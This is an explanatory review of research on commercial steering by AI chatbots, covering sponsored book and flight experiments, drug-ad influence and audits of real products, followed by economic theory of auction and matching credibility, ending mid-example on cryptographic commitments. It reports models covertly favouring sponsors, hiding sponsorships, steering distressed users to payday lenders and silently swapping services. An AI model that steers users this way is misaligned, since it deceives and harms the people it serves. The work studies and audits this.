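In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. For each participant, the researchers marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the rest. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Qwen3 235b.

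There were five versions of the task. "Detection" in the table is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were sponsored. It is zero for anyone who noticed no bias. The last column concerns a choice between keeping the book and taking $1. Participants made this choice twice, before and after the researchers told them about the sponsorship.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection | Change in share keeping the book |
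|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

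Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Putting sponsored books first had little effect, and the difference between the search page and the neutral chatbot was too small to distinguish from zero. The rate more than doubled when the chatbot was told to persuade, and no model differed significantly from the others.

The weak effect of placement probably depends on how many options people see. The chatbot retrieved five books at a time, and participants could swipe through them. When Alexa offers only one pack of batteries, the operator can steer the shopper without persuasion, simply by choosing which pack to offer.

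The chatbots rarely invented facts. They wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and they attached warnings and reservations to the unsponsored books. Conversations in which a chatbot criticized the alternatives were more likely to end with a sponsored choice than conversations in which it only praised the sponsored book. The chatbots chose their own tactics, so this is only a correlation, but it suggests that checking an assistant's statements for falsehoods would miss most of the persuasion.

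Labelling sponsored books lowered the share of people choosing one by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The reported standard errors are compatible with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of 1, so labels may have helped. The comparison is also slightly imperfect, because the labelled version ran in February 2026 and the unlabelled one in January. More than half of the people shown the labels still chose a sponsored book. An earlier experiment, *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), put advertisements inside chatbot answers and also found that people often failed to recognise them even when the answer disclosed them.

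Most participants did not report any bias. Only 22.3% of those who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot did, compared with 14.6% of those who talked to the one that concealed its persuasion. Those who reported a bias were usually right about which books the chatbot was promoting. Of the books they named, 80% were sponsored in the open condition and 68% in the concealed condition.

Between 30% and 39% of participants kept their book instead of taking the dollar, with no significant difference between versions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots created real conviction. But the choice is only a rough measure of the loss from steering, because it compares the book with a dollar instead of with the book the participant would have picked with honest advice. Someone steered to a book worth 50 cents less to them could easily make the same choice with either book. Most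 people preferred the dollar to a book with an average price of $7.40, so they may not have cared much which book they got.

The experiment also covered only one session and one cheap product. People might grow more suspicious or more trusting over many sessions. A real advertiser would target the readers most likely to want its book, which could make persuasion more effective than it was with randomly chosen books.

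### Twenty-three models with a sponsor

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested how models respond to scripted customers. They gave each model a system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator writes and users don't see. It described a flight-booking site with several sponsoring airlines and encouraged the model to favour them, without requiring it to. In the basic test, the model could recommend a sponsored flight or one from a non-sponsor at about half the price. The researchers chose the sponsors at random for each trial so that a model's bias towards a particular airline would not distort the results.

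Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. The researchers also tested six other ways in which a sponsor's interest can conflict with a user's.

| Conflict | What the models did |
|---|---|
| The user asks to book an airline that isn't a sponsor | GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored flight 88% of the time, Grok 4.1 Fast every time |
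| The model describes both flights | When it mentioned the sponsored flight, Grok 4.1 Fast described it more favourably 96% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 at most 4% |
| Knowing about the sponsorship might put the user off | On average, models that brought up the sponsored flight left out the sponsorship 65% of the time; GPT-5.1 did so 89% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 98% |
| The sponsored flight has a drawback, its price | Models left out the price 21% of the time on average, but most of the newer ones almost never did |
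| The user wants help with a maths problem, and study services are sponsors | Every model solved the problem; Grok 4.1 Fast also mentioned a sponsor in 47% of answers, GPT-5.1 in none |
| The user is in financial trouble, and payday lenders are sponsors | Claude Opus 4.5 almost never suggested the lenders; the nine other models tested did so in at least 60% of answers |

Payday loans are short-term and very expensive. In that test and the maths test, the system prompt told the model to promote sponsors only when "doing so is necessary for the user's benefit". Most models suggested the lenders anyway, so such an instruction from an operator gives users little protection.

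Claude Opus 4.5 described the flights even-handedly but almost never told the user that one of the airlines was a sponsor. A model that brings up a flight because of a sponsorship without saying so is covertly steering the user, even if it describes the flight accurately. An operator could fix this by labeling sponsored flights on the screen instead of relying on the model to disclose the sponsorship.

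Models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed well off (64%) than to users who seemed poor (49%). The gap tended to widen when models reasoned before answering. An auditor who tested only one kind of user could therefore get a misleading figure.

Most models changed their behaviour when the researchers told them to consider only the customer's interest. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini were exceptions. Almost any added instruction made them recommend the sponsored flight more often, and the rate often passed 90% even when the instruction was to put the customer first. A regulator therefore cannot tell how an assistant behaves just by reading its operator's system prompt, even if the prompt is well-meaning.

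### A repeat of the test, and a request that defeats the sponsor

*Just Ask for a Table* repeated these experiments on ten open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time and the OpenAI models 53.0%. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rates fell to 1.0% for the open-weight models and zero for the OpenAI models.

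The request probably works so well because the two flights had comparable schedules and very different prices. Once both prices are in a table, the sponsored flight looks clearly worse. A table would help less if the options differed in how quiet or trustworthy they were, since the assistant would have to rate those qualities and its ratings could be biased too. Users also have to suspect a problem before they think of asking, and few shoppers in the book experiment suspected one.

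The results were worse for users in financial distress, who can't be expected to compare lenders this carefully. The two OpenAI models suggested a payday lender in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 out of 1,000.

The repeat also showed that errors in an automated judge can distort an audit. Both teams used another language model to judge whether each of thousands of answers favoured the sponsor. In the first attempt at the repeat, the judge reached its text limit before giving a verdict, and the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7% instead of about 65%. In another early version, the judge had access to the tested model's private reasoning. Because the word "sponsoring" appeared there, the judge recorded that the model had told the user about the sponsorship, which reduced the measured rate of concealment from about 96% to 3%. Either error would have made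 the models look honest, and readers could not have detected it from a published table of results.

### Influence without an instruction

An operator may promise never to tell its model to favour advertisers. The model may favour them anyway if it reads their advertisements.

In *Ad-verse Effects*, published in The Lancet Digital Health in November 2026, Mahmud Omar, Girish Nadkarni and colleagues tested whether drug advertisements affect which drugs AI models choose. They gave 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 33 cases written by physicians, according to Shryock (2026) in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*. Each model received a case either alone or just after a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement, with the same patient and treatment options. Over about 258,000 responses, the models chose the advertised drug 35% of the time without the advertisement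 and 47.6% with it.

According to *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude : une publicité suffit à orienter leurs recommandations de médicaments* (2026), a French account of the study, the advertisement described the drug but did not ask the model to recommend it. The effect varied widely between AI companies. It was over 20 points for the three Gemini models and between 3 and 18 points for OpenAI's, with no clear effect for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6. In four combinations of model and case, the advertisement moved the model from never choosing the drug to always choosing it.

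The advertisements mostly shifted choices between medically acceptable treatments. They did not clearly lead the models to recommend unproven supplements or unsuitable drugs. This is somewhat reassuring for patients, but it also makes the influence hard to notice, because a doctor checking the answer would find nothing wrong. When the models explained their choices in their own words, they mentioned the advertisement only 29.9% of the time. Models that chose the advertised drug repeated about half of the advertisement's arguments, compared with a fifth for models that did not.

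Whether this counts as hidden steering depends on what the operator knows and tells its users. If an operator puts the advertisements it sells where its model can read them, and the model behaves like the Gemini models in this test, then the operator's claim that advertisements don't affect the answers is false. The operator can avoid this problem by keeping advertisements out of the model's input.

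A "Sponsored" label can make a model less likely to choose an option. The review of earlier work in *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) reports this result from Wang's tests of tool listings and from a study by Allouah, Besbes and colleagues. But Wadi and Ma found in September 2026 that the penalty weakens when the system prompt says the agent works for a booking platform, even without an instruction to promote anyone. The model seems to infer whose interests it should serve from the description of its employer.

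Models may also favour the company that made them. Experimenters can't vary who owns a product, so they need a benchmark for where it should rank. Dash and colleagues' Alexa study used the ranking on Amazon's own website. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* reports a study that used scores on public tests. When models in that study recommended AI products, they ranked those affiliated with their own maker about 0.2 places higher than the scores justified, which is equivalent to one place in every five lists. The same review reports that hiring systems favoured options associated with their own provider, and that coding models sometimes replaced a service the user had asked for with another one without saying so.

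The scores used in this kind of yardstick may miss ways in which the products of a model's maker are better. Comparing models from different companies helps with this problem. Suppose company A's model puts A's product first in 60% of lists, and other companies' models do so in 40%. If all the models have the same information about the product, its quality can't explain the 20-point gap. The gap could still be unintentional, because A's model may have been trained on more text about A's products.

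The newest Claude model tested in these experiments is Opus 4.6, but by November 2026 Pouryousef and colleagues were using Opus 5.5 as a research assistant. OpenAI, Google and xAI have also released newer models than the ones tested. The newer models may still steer users. Wu and colleagues found that larger Claude and Gemini models treated users better than smaller ones did, but that larger Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama models treated them worse. In *Just Ask for a Table*, two Qwen models from February and April 2026 recommended the expensive sponsored flight in 81% and 73% of trials.

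### How to audit for steering

An auditor could test payoff-invariance directly by running the assistant twice on a user's request with a fixed set of options, changing only the commissions. The wording of the request, the user's history, the prices, the order of the options and the number of free places stay the same.

Language models give different answers on different runs, so a single pair of runs can't show that a commission changed the answer. Suppose an auditor runs 200 hotel requests twice, once with the Harbour and the Station paying the same commission and once with the Station paying double. The assistant gives the same answer both times for 150 requests. For 35 it switches from the Harbour to the Station when the Station's commission rises, and for 15 it switches the other way. The higher commission has moved a net 20 of the 200 bookings to the Station, or 10 percentage points.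 If the commission made no difference, the 50 switches should split about evenly, and McNemar's test shows that a split at least as lopsided as 35 to 15 would occur less than 1% of the time.

The second run is needed because models favour some products even when nobody pays for it. Counting how often an assistant recommends the providers that pay most therefore cannot show whether the payments influenced it. *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) describes a study in Nature Health in which five models strongly favoured well-known drug brands over other products with the same active ingredient. If famous brands also happened to pay higher commissions, the count would wrongly flag an assistant that commissions had not influenced. Agreement between models would not rule out this error, because all five favoured familiar names. The book and flight experiments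 avoided the problem by choosing the sponsors at random.

Wu and colleagues came close to the ideal test in a further experiment. They told the models how much money the user had and set the commission at 1%, 10% or 20%. They then fitted this formula to the recommendations:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α − β × (extra price / user's wealth) + γ × (commission rate × ticket price).

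Here α is a model's general readiness to recommend a sponsor, β is its sensitivity to what the extra cost means for this user, and γ is its sensitivity to what the company earns. On a $1,350 ticket, raising the commission rate from 1% to 20% raises the commission from $13.50 to $270. A payoff-invariant model's recommendations would not change with the commission, so γ would be zero, and they would not depend on the list of sponsors either.

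Most models had a high α and responded to the user's finances. Their response to the commission was much less consistent, and for several models γ was close to zero or negative. One reason may be that a model that nearly always recommends the sponsor can't recommend it much more often. An audit should therefore include a run in which no provider pays anything, because varying the rate between 1% and 20% might show almost no change in a model that strongly favors sponsors.

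Liu's *TourMart* applies the paired method to travel assistants by comparing a commission-driven sales message, written by a small language model, with a plain factual template. Another model plays the traveller and scores how suitable, trustworthy, risky and urgent the package seems. A fixed formula then adds the message's effect to the package's value minus its price, and the traveller accepts if the total is high enough. In the main setting, the message can shift the perceived value by at most 5% of the traveller's budget.

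With a Qwen model as the traveller, the sales message led to a net 11 extra acceptances in 143 pairs, or 7.69 percentage points. With a Llama model, the difference was 3.50 points, too small to be conclusive. In a longer run of 270 pairs, the Llama traveller changed its decision eight times, always towards accepting. Eight changes in the same direction would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

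Liu proposes that a company could report such a result as the number of extra "commission-steered recommendations per 100 paired traveler sessions". The experiment doesn't fully support that wording. The travellers were simulated, and Liu acknowledges that real ones might respond differently. All 143 cases were close calls, in which a small push could change the decision, so the effect across ordinary bookings should be smaller. The assistant also offered the same package in both runs, so the result measures how well it sold the package. An assistant that always picked the hotel paying the highest commission but described it plainly and factually would score zero. Some of the 7.69 points may also reflect ordinary salesmanship.

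The method usefully checks the messages themselves, because travellers may well reject a garbled message and an auditor could then mistake poor writing for honesty. Under a strict test, the Qwen model that wrote the messages refused or hedged in 55.9% of cases. A Llama model that Liu tried in the same role included internal codes in more than 80% of its messages.

### What auditors have found in real products

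An operator could run paired audits on its own assistant today because it controls the commissions. Outsiders can mostly only observe the assistant's behavior. Pouryousef and colleagues know of only one audit of advertisements in a deployed chatbot, *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads* by Lurie, Encarnación, Friedler and Metaxa. It found that ChatGPT shows advertisements below its response and separate from the generated text, as OpenAI describes. This doesn't establish whether payments affect the response.

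Auditors also need to test what users actually see. Many experiments send questions to a model through its API, the connection meant for software developers. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) argues that audits of product recommendations should use the consumer websites, because shoppers don't use APIs. Its researchers put 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT and Gemini, through both their websites and their APIs, and to Google's AI Overviews.

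Advertising also depends on the type of account. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, subscribers to Plus, Pro and business plans see no advertisements, and nor do users whom OpenAI identifies as under 18. A difference between the answers that paying and non-paying users get would prove little, because the two groups may also get different models. An advertiser could run a better test by switching its own campaign on and off on randomly chosen days and counting how often ChatGPT's answers mention its product. If the product came up more often on days with advertising, the payment would be the likely cause, provided the advertiser had changed nothing else. A null result would be weaker evidence, since OpenAI might favour regular advertisers regardless of what they spend on a given day.

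*Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* found only two studies of commercial structure or of models repeatedly choosing the same brand, and neither showed systematic commercial steering. So few studies are weak evidence in either direction.

The best field data concern the tools that assistants use. Pouryousef and colleagues searched for advertising among servers that use the Model Context Protocol. In November 2026 they contacted 332,130 server addresses, and 101,363 responded without requiring credentials. They sent ordinary questions to the tools that were safe to call and checked the responses for paid content. They also read the code of 122,656 packages for local installation.

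The researchers found evidence of advertising on only 579 of the open servers (0.57%), and 226 of these returned actual advertisements. Only 52 of the packages did so. Both figures are lower bounds, because the researchers couldn't inspect servers that require a login. The share of servers with advertising may also differ from the share of recommendations it affects, since a few popular tools could reach more users than thousands of obscure ones.

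Only 9.3% of the advertisements the researchers found carried an explicit "sponsored" label. The researchers also looked for five pieces of information that American and European guidance calls for, such as the advertiser's name and the reason for showing the advertisement, and 42.2% of the advertisements had none of them. Almost two-thirds of the links didn't show their destination, usually because they went through a redirect on the tool developer's own site. The main ad-blocking list recognised only 4.5% of the links.

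The researchers also sent some tools a bare topic and then the same topic phrased as a purchase, "buy … online". Adding the intention to buy changed many of the advertisements, whereas repeating a question word for word brought back nearly identical ones. It did not change whether a tool labelled its advertisements.

In most of the cases that Pouryousef and colleagues could trace, the tool's developer had inserted the advertisement, typically as a link that earns a commission on any sale. The money goes to the developer, not the company that runs the assistant. Under the definition used here, this isn't hidden steering by the operator, although it may be just as bad for the user. If a "Sponsored" label makes models less likely to choose an option, developers also have a reason to leave the label off.

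Even an honest label reaches the user only through the assistant, which can repeat, reword or drop it. Pouryousef and colleagues measured only what the tools sent, so it is still unknown how often the label appears in the assistant's answer. In the flight experiments, models told to favour a sponsor usually did not mention the sponsorship, which suggests that labels may often be dropped.

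## Whether users can detect or rule out a hidden departure from the announced rule

Outside auditors usually can't vary the commissions an operator receives, so they have to rely on indirect statistical evidence. Each user, however, knows what she asked for and what she got. If the operator breaks its announced rule, she may notice that her result could not have come from that rule. Economists have worked out when users can detect such a departure, first for auctions and then for matching.

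### An invented rival bid

In a second-price auction, everyone submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidders do best by bidding what the item is worth to them, because a bid affects whether the bidder wins but not what she pays. Suppose Greta bids $100 for a clock and the next bid is $70. She should pay $70, but the auctioneer claims that somebody else bid $99 and charges her that amount.

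Greta sees only her own bid, the fact that she won, and the price. Under the announced rules, a rival bid of $99 would have led to exactly this. Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, call such a bid an *innocent explanation*, meaning a set of reports by others that would make what a participant sees consistent with the announced rule. The losing bidders also have an innocent explanation, since they would have lost anyway. A *safe deviation* is a departure from the rule that leaves every participant with an innocent explanation. A rule is *credible* if the person running it can't gain from any safe deviation. The second-price auction is not credible, because the person running it can gain from this one.

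Announcing the price to everyone would not expose the lie, because each loser could assume that another loser had bid $99. Akbarpour and Li quote an auctioneer in Connecticut who admitted charging an elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when the next bid was much lower. The auctioneer's wife, who ran the business with him, was the one who objected.

Two other kinds of auction are credible. In a first-price auction, the winner pays her own bid, so she would notice any overcharge, but she has a reason to bid less than her true value. In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left. The auctioneer can still invent rival bids, but each one might drive the real bidder away, so an auctioneer who has set the best minimum price does best by following the rules.

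| | One sealed bid each | Honest bidding is the best policy | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price auction | Yes | Yes | No |
| First-price auction | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ascending auction | No | Yes | Yes |

Akbarpour and Li prove that an auction that maximizes revenue and charges only the winner cannot have all three properties. They call this a trilemma.

They also describe a middleman who passes a seller's price on to a buyer and takes a 10% commission. He can quote the buyer a higher price and keep the difference. The buyer assumes the seller asked for more, and the seller gets the price he asked for. An assistant that relays a hotel's price could do the same, unless the traveller pays the hotel directly or sees its bill.

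### When the seller has secrets too

In Akbarpour and Li's model, bidders know what minimum price the auctioneer should set. In *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*, Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025) study a seller with private costs and find that even the first-price auction is no longer credible.

In their example, with the amounts scaled up, two bidders each value an item at $100 or $200 with equal probability. The item costs the seller either nothing or $70, and only she knows which. The announced rule sets a minimum price of $100 if her cost is zero and $200 if it is $70. When the minimum is $100, a bidder who values the item at $200 bids about $167.

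Suppose the seller's cost is zero and the first bidder offers $167. If she follows the rule, she gets $167 whatever the second bidder does. If she instead tells the second bidder that the minimum is $200, he pays it half the time, and otherwise she still has the first offer, so she earns about $183 on average. The second bidder thinks he is dealing with a high-cost seller, and the first bidder, if he loses, thinks someone matched or beat his bid.

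In this small example the seller could earn just as much by always setting the minimum at $200, which would be credible. But Banchio and colleagues prove that when values and costs can fall anywhere in a range, no auction in which each bidder acts only once is both credible and as profitable as possible. The ascending auction is still both. A first-price auction becomes credible again if the seller announces the minimum publicly, because she then can't tell different bidders different minimums. She has some reason to do this, since bidders who expect the trick will bid less.

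An assistant's operator is in a similar position to this seller, because it has private costs and commissions and talks to each user separately. If it doesn't offer a cheap option, the user can suppose that the option was too expensive for the operator to provide.

*Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (Lovén, Gujar and colleagues, 2026) extends the trilemma to markets in which many services share limited capacity. Its running example is a personal AI agent on a phone that buys computing and sensor data as its user walks through a building. In simulated markets, inventing bidders raised the operator's revenue by 0.9–2.2% of the total value created, while tampering with a price raised it by at most 0.02%. Neither trick reduced the total value, so checking that services went to the agents who valued them most would not have detected either.

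Lovén and colleagues prove that the operator can restore credibility by publishing the bids or committing to them in advance. Under further conditions, credibility is also restored if the operator has no claim on the revenue, but even a small ownership stake is enough to lose it again. With either remedy, a supplier that gets a share of the payments can still understate its capacity.

### What announcing deferred acceptance commits an operator to

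An operator can also cheat by changing who gets what, without changing any price. In Möller's model of matching, each user knows the whole assignment, how the providers rank users, and the announced rule, but not how the other users rank providers. Möller calls a rule *transparent* if it has no safe deviations. This is stricter than credibility because it also covers mistakes and departures that earn the operator nothing.

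Letting users choose in a fixed order is transparent. Each user can see what the people ahead of her took, so she knows which providers were left. If the operator departs from the rule, the first user affected can see that nobody ahead of her took the provider she should have had.

Few other rules are transparent. Möller proves that a strategy-proof rule that is stable or efficient is transparent only if it is dictatorial, meaning that users choose one after another in this way. (A rule is efficient if no other assignment would make someone better off and nobody worse off.) The order doesn't have to be fixed, since one user's choice may determine who goes next. Deferred acceptance is transparent only if it always gives the same result as a fixed order, which requires the providers to agree on how to rank users.

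An operator that announces user-proposing deferred acceptance has in effect committed only to producing a stable matching. If the matching is unstable, some user can see that a provider she prefers has a free place or has taken someone it ranks below her. If the matching is stable, each user can suppose that everyone else got their first choice, in which case deferred acceptance would have produced the matching she sees.

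Users are even less able to check a promise of efficiency. Suppose Yusuf has first claim on the last room at the Harbour and Zoe has first claim on the last room at the Station, but each would prefer the other's room. The announced rule lets them trade, but the operator leaves them where they are. Yusuf sees that Zoe has the room she had first claim on and assumes she wanted it, and Zoe assumes the same about him. Neither can discover the missed trade alone, because that requires knowing both users' preferences.

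### Three users, each with an innocent explanation

In the three-user market, user-proposing deferred acceptance gives every user her first choice. The operator instead selects another stable assignment, which gives every user her last choice. With the commissions assumed earlier, the operator earns $90 instead of $30. Each user sees the whole assignment and asks whether the announced rule could have produced it.

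| | What she gets | What she can suppose | What would have happened under the announced rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | s3 | u2 ranked s1 first and u3 ranked s2 first | s1 turns u1 down for u2, s2 turns her down for u3, and she gets s3 |
| u2 | s1 | u1 ranked s3 first and u3 ranked s2 first | s2 turns u2 down for u3, s3 turns her down for u1, and she gets s1 |
| u3 | s2 | u1 ranked s3 first and u2 ranked s1 first | s3 turns u3 down for u1, s1 turns her down for u2, and she gets s2 |

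Each rejection is one that the provider would have made, given its ranking. Each of the three users wrongly concludes that she alone was denied her first choice.

Möller also considers an authority that can guarantee that the rule it actually uses is strategy-proof. User-proposing deferred acceptance then becomes transparent, because it is the only stable rule that is strategy-proof for users. But the three users cannot check such a guarantee from a single result.

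### How many users have to compare notes

If u1 and u2 show each other their lists and results, they can tell that the operator departed from the announced rule. Both got their last choice, so under that rule each must have proposed to all three providers, and every provider would have received at least two proposals. But with three users and three places, deferred acceptance stops as soon as every provider has received a proposal, so at least one provider receives only one. The same argument works for any other pair of users.

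The operator can avoid this by giving everyone her second choice, which earns it $60. u1 and u2 can then explain both their results by supposing that u3 ranked s1 first. In that case s1 would have turned u1 down for u3, u1 would have displaced u2 at s2, and u2 would have gone to s3. Every other pair has a similar explanation, so only all three users together can prove that the operator broke the rule.

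Grigoryan and Möller (2024), in *A Theory of Auditability for Allocation Mechanisms*, turn this into a measure. A group of users detects a departure if no lists from the people outside the group would make the announced rule produce the group's results. For a given set of lists, the *auditability index* is the number of users that is enough to detect any departure, if they are the right users:

index = max over departures of [ size of the smallest group that detects the departure ].

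The worst-case index is the highest value over all possible lists.

Two users together can always detect a departure from Immediate Acceptance, a rule that many school districts use. Under this rule, all users apply to their first choices, and each provider permanently accepts the applicants it ranks highest until it is full. Rejected users then apply to their second choices, and so on. If the operator had announced this rule in the three-user market, u1 and u2 could have detected that the all-last-choice matching violated it. u1 ranked s1 first, so s1 would have been filled in the first round, but s1 went to u2, who ranked it third.

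However, Immediate Acceptance isn't strategy-proof. If a user applies first to a popular provider and is rejected, her second choice may already be full, so she may do better by ranking her second choice first.

Under deferred acceptance, detecting a departure from the rule can require all users to pool their information. Grigoryan and Möller prove this with a market of any size in which each user has a different first choice, so the rule should give everyone their first choice. The operator swaps the assignments of two users, Kofi and Lina, so each gets their second choice, which is the other's first choice. Each of the two providers ranks the user it gained first and the user it lost last.

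An auditor who has every list except Kofi's cannot rule out that Kofi ranked Lina's favourite first, which would explain the match without a departure from the announced rule. The same problem arises if the only missing list belongs to Mona, an unrelated user. She may have applied first to Kofi's favourite, which would have turned Kofi away. He would then have displaced Lina at her favourite, Lina would have displaced Mona at Kofi's favourite, and Mona would have ended up with her current provider. The auditor needs every list to rule out all such explanations.

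Under Immediate Acceptance, one pair of users is enough to detect a departure, but an auditor who sees a random tenth of users has about a 1% chance of including a particular pair. Under deferred acceptance, an auditor who is missing even one user could not prove that the operator made the swap.

When there is only one stable matching, two users are enough to detect any departure from deferred acceptance, because the departure creates a blocking pair. The user in that pair can detect it by comparing lists with the person who has her place. In large random markets with unequal numbers on the two sides, very few users have different partners in different stable matchings, so two users could expose a departure that changed the match of almost anyone outside that small group. The index can still be high in these markets, because one hard-to-detect departure is enough to raise it. Grigoryan and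 Möller assume equal numbers, and in their setting deferred acceptance nearly always has a high index.

*Auditability in School Choice* (Grigoryan and Möller, 2024) finds that two users are also enough to detect a departure from the rule when people choose in a fixed order. That rule is strategy-proof and transparent, and an assistant that serves people in order of arrival comes close to following it. But the rule's results can be unstable.

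### The medical match and other broken promises

In 1997 Roth and Peranson confirmed the 1995 complaint that the organisers of the US medical residency match had not used the manipulation-proof rule they had promised new doctors. Matching theory suggests why the doctors would have had trouble discovering this themselves. A stable matching rule can be manipulation-proof for doctors only if the doctors propose. If the hospitals propose, the results are still stable, and each doctor can suppose that hospitals preferred her rivals. Möller notes that the misconduct came to light only through thorough outside investigation, as did later problems in Chicago's schools. Chicago's inspector general audited more than 18,200 elementary admissions for 2016–17, and nearly 6,900 failed.

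In 2020 Boston's school system wrongly rejected dozens of applicants to its most selective schools. The error was discovered when a tutor noticed that a student's grades didn't match her official admission score. The tutor didn't need anyone else's data because the mistake was in one of the inputs, and the student had her own record of it. Someone using an assistant could make the same kind of check if she could see what the operator had recorded about her.

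### What an assistant's user can see

In *Credibility in School Choice*, Sirguiado and Xie (2026) vary how much of the assignment each student sees. Whoever runs deferred acceptance cannot secretly favour a student if students see the whole assignment, but often can if they see only their own places. Sirguiado and Xie believe most real school systems are closer to the second case.

They count a departure only if it helps at least one student, because they have favouritism in mind. An operator that wants commissions doesn't need to help any user, so Möller's broader definition fits an assistant better. For example, giving all three users their last choice helps none of them.

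| | Others' results | How providers rank users | The rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder in Akbarpour and Li | Not visible | The highest bid wins in the standard auctions | Known |
| User in Möller | All visible | Known | Known |
| Student in Sirguiado and Xie | All, some or none visible | Known | Known |
| Someone using an assistant | Not visible | Usually unknown | Usually known only in outline |

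In the three-user market, users who see only their own results cannot detect any departure. Each can explain getting her first, second or third choice by supposing suitable preference lists for the other two. The operator can therefore use any of the six possible matchings, including the three unstable ones. For example, u3 would know that something was wrong if she could see that s1 was matched with u1, whom it ranks below her, but from her own result alone she can suppose that s1 was matched with u2.

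A user's own result can still expose some departures. Suppose a hotel has twenty rooms and ranks her among its top twenty guests. Deferred acceptance can't give her anything she likes less than that hotel. But she can use this fact only if she knows both the ranking and the number of rooms. Otherwise, for all she knows, the hotel was full.

Even a clear violation of a user's list may have an innocent explanation. If the assistant books a hotel she said she would refuse, she may think it misunderstood her. In the auction and school models, participants submit their own bids and lists, so they know what they reported. But an assistant often writes the list from a conversation, and the user may never see it.

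Ties between users cause another problem, because the operator decides how to break them. Sirguiado and Xie show that if a partly hidden lottery breaks ties, deferred acceptance isn't credible even when everyone sees the whole assignment. They mention a 2015 case in Washington, D.C., where officials approved seven requests from politically connected families to bypass the school lottery.

Sirguiado and Xie find that Immediate Acceptance is less credible than deferred acceptance, however much students see. This is compatible with Grigoryan and Möller's comparison, which favors Immediate Acceptance, because that advantage appears only when users pool their lists. Someone using an assistant has no easy way to find the stranger who got the room she wanted, let alone persuade that stranger to share a list.

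Publishing one number for each provider would make a hidden departure much easier to detect. Suppose each hotel scores guests, and the operator publishes the lowest score that each full hotel accepted. If the Harbour's figure is 62, a guest with a score of 70 who preferred the Harbour but was sent elsewhere knows that something is wrong. If the operator falsely published 75, any guest at the Harbour with a score between 62 and 74 would notice that she should not be there. Möller shows that users can detect any unstable result this way, even if they see nobody else's match, provided that each guest knows her true score and everyone sees the same published figures.

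### What repeated use gives away

Users can learn more if they deal with the same rule many times. *Calibrated Mechanism Design* (Doval and Smolin, 2026) studies a designer that uses private information in a fixed rule.

In one of their examples, with the amounts scaled up, demand is equally likely to be high or low, and the seller knows which. A buyer values the product at $50 or $100. The chance that she values it at $100 is two in three when demand is high and one in three when demand is low. The seller gives the product away when demand is low and charges $150 when demand is high.

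A buyer who values the product at $100 thinks that demand is high with probability 2/3, so she expects to pay $100 on average. One who values it at $50 expects to pay $50. Both are just willing to take part, and the seller captures all the value. But if demand stays the same and the seller repeats the offer, the buyer learns from the first price whether demand is high, and she won't come back if she had to pay $150.

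Doval and Smolin prove that, with one very patient user, a fixed rule can achieve only what the designer could achieve by first revealing some of its information and then using a rule that doesn't depend on the rest. If the hidden state doesn't affect what the product is worth to users, the designer can do no better than reveal the state completely.

This limits how long an operator can exploit its private information with a fixed rule, but it probably protects a shopper who reorders groceries every week more than a traveller who books one trip. The protection also depends on what the user observes. The buyer in the example sees the price, but an assistant's user may never see a commission or the hotel she didn't get. Doval and Smolin also assume that the designer keeps to its rule, so their result doesn't show that users would notice if an operator changed the rule without telling them.

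### Proving that a hidden rule was followed

Publishing the complete rule and all the data would let anyone check the results, but operators want to protect trade secrets and users want privacy. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2026), in *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, show that an operator can prove things about its rule without revealing it. Their method has three steps:

1. The operator sends users a *cryptographic commitment* to its rule. This works like a sealed envelope that users can't open and whose contents the operator can't change. The operator adds a proof that the rule inside has certain properties.
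2. Users submit their reports.
3. The operator announces the result and proves that the sealed rule produces it from those reports.

The proofs are *zero-knowledge proofs*, which convince the person checking them that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

A small example shows how a commitment works. A seller wants to fix a price between $0 and $7 without revealing it. She chooses $5, which is 101 in binary. Both sides use the numbers 2 and 3, which neither of them picked, and keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. For each binary digit, the seller picks a secret exponent. She raises 3 to that power if the digit is 1, and 2 if it is 0. With the exponents 4, 7 and 9, she gets

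3⁴ → 12, 2⁷ → 13, 3⁹ → 18,

and sends the buyer 12, 13 and 18.

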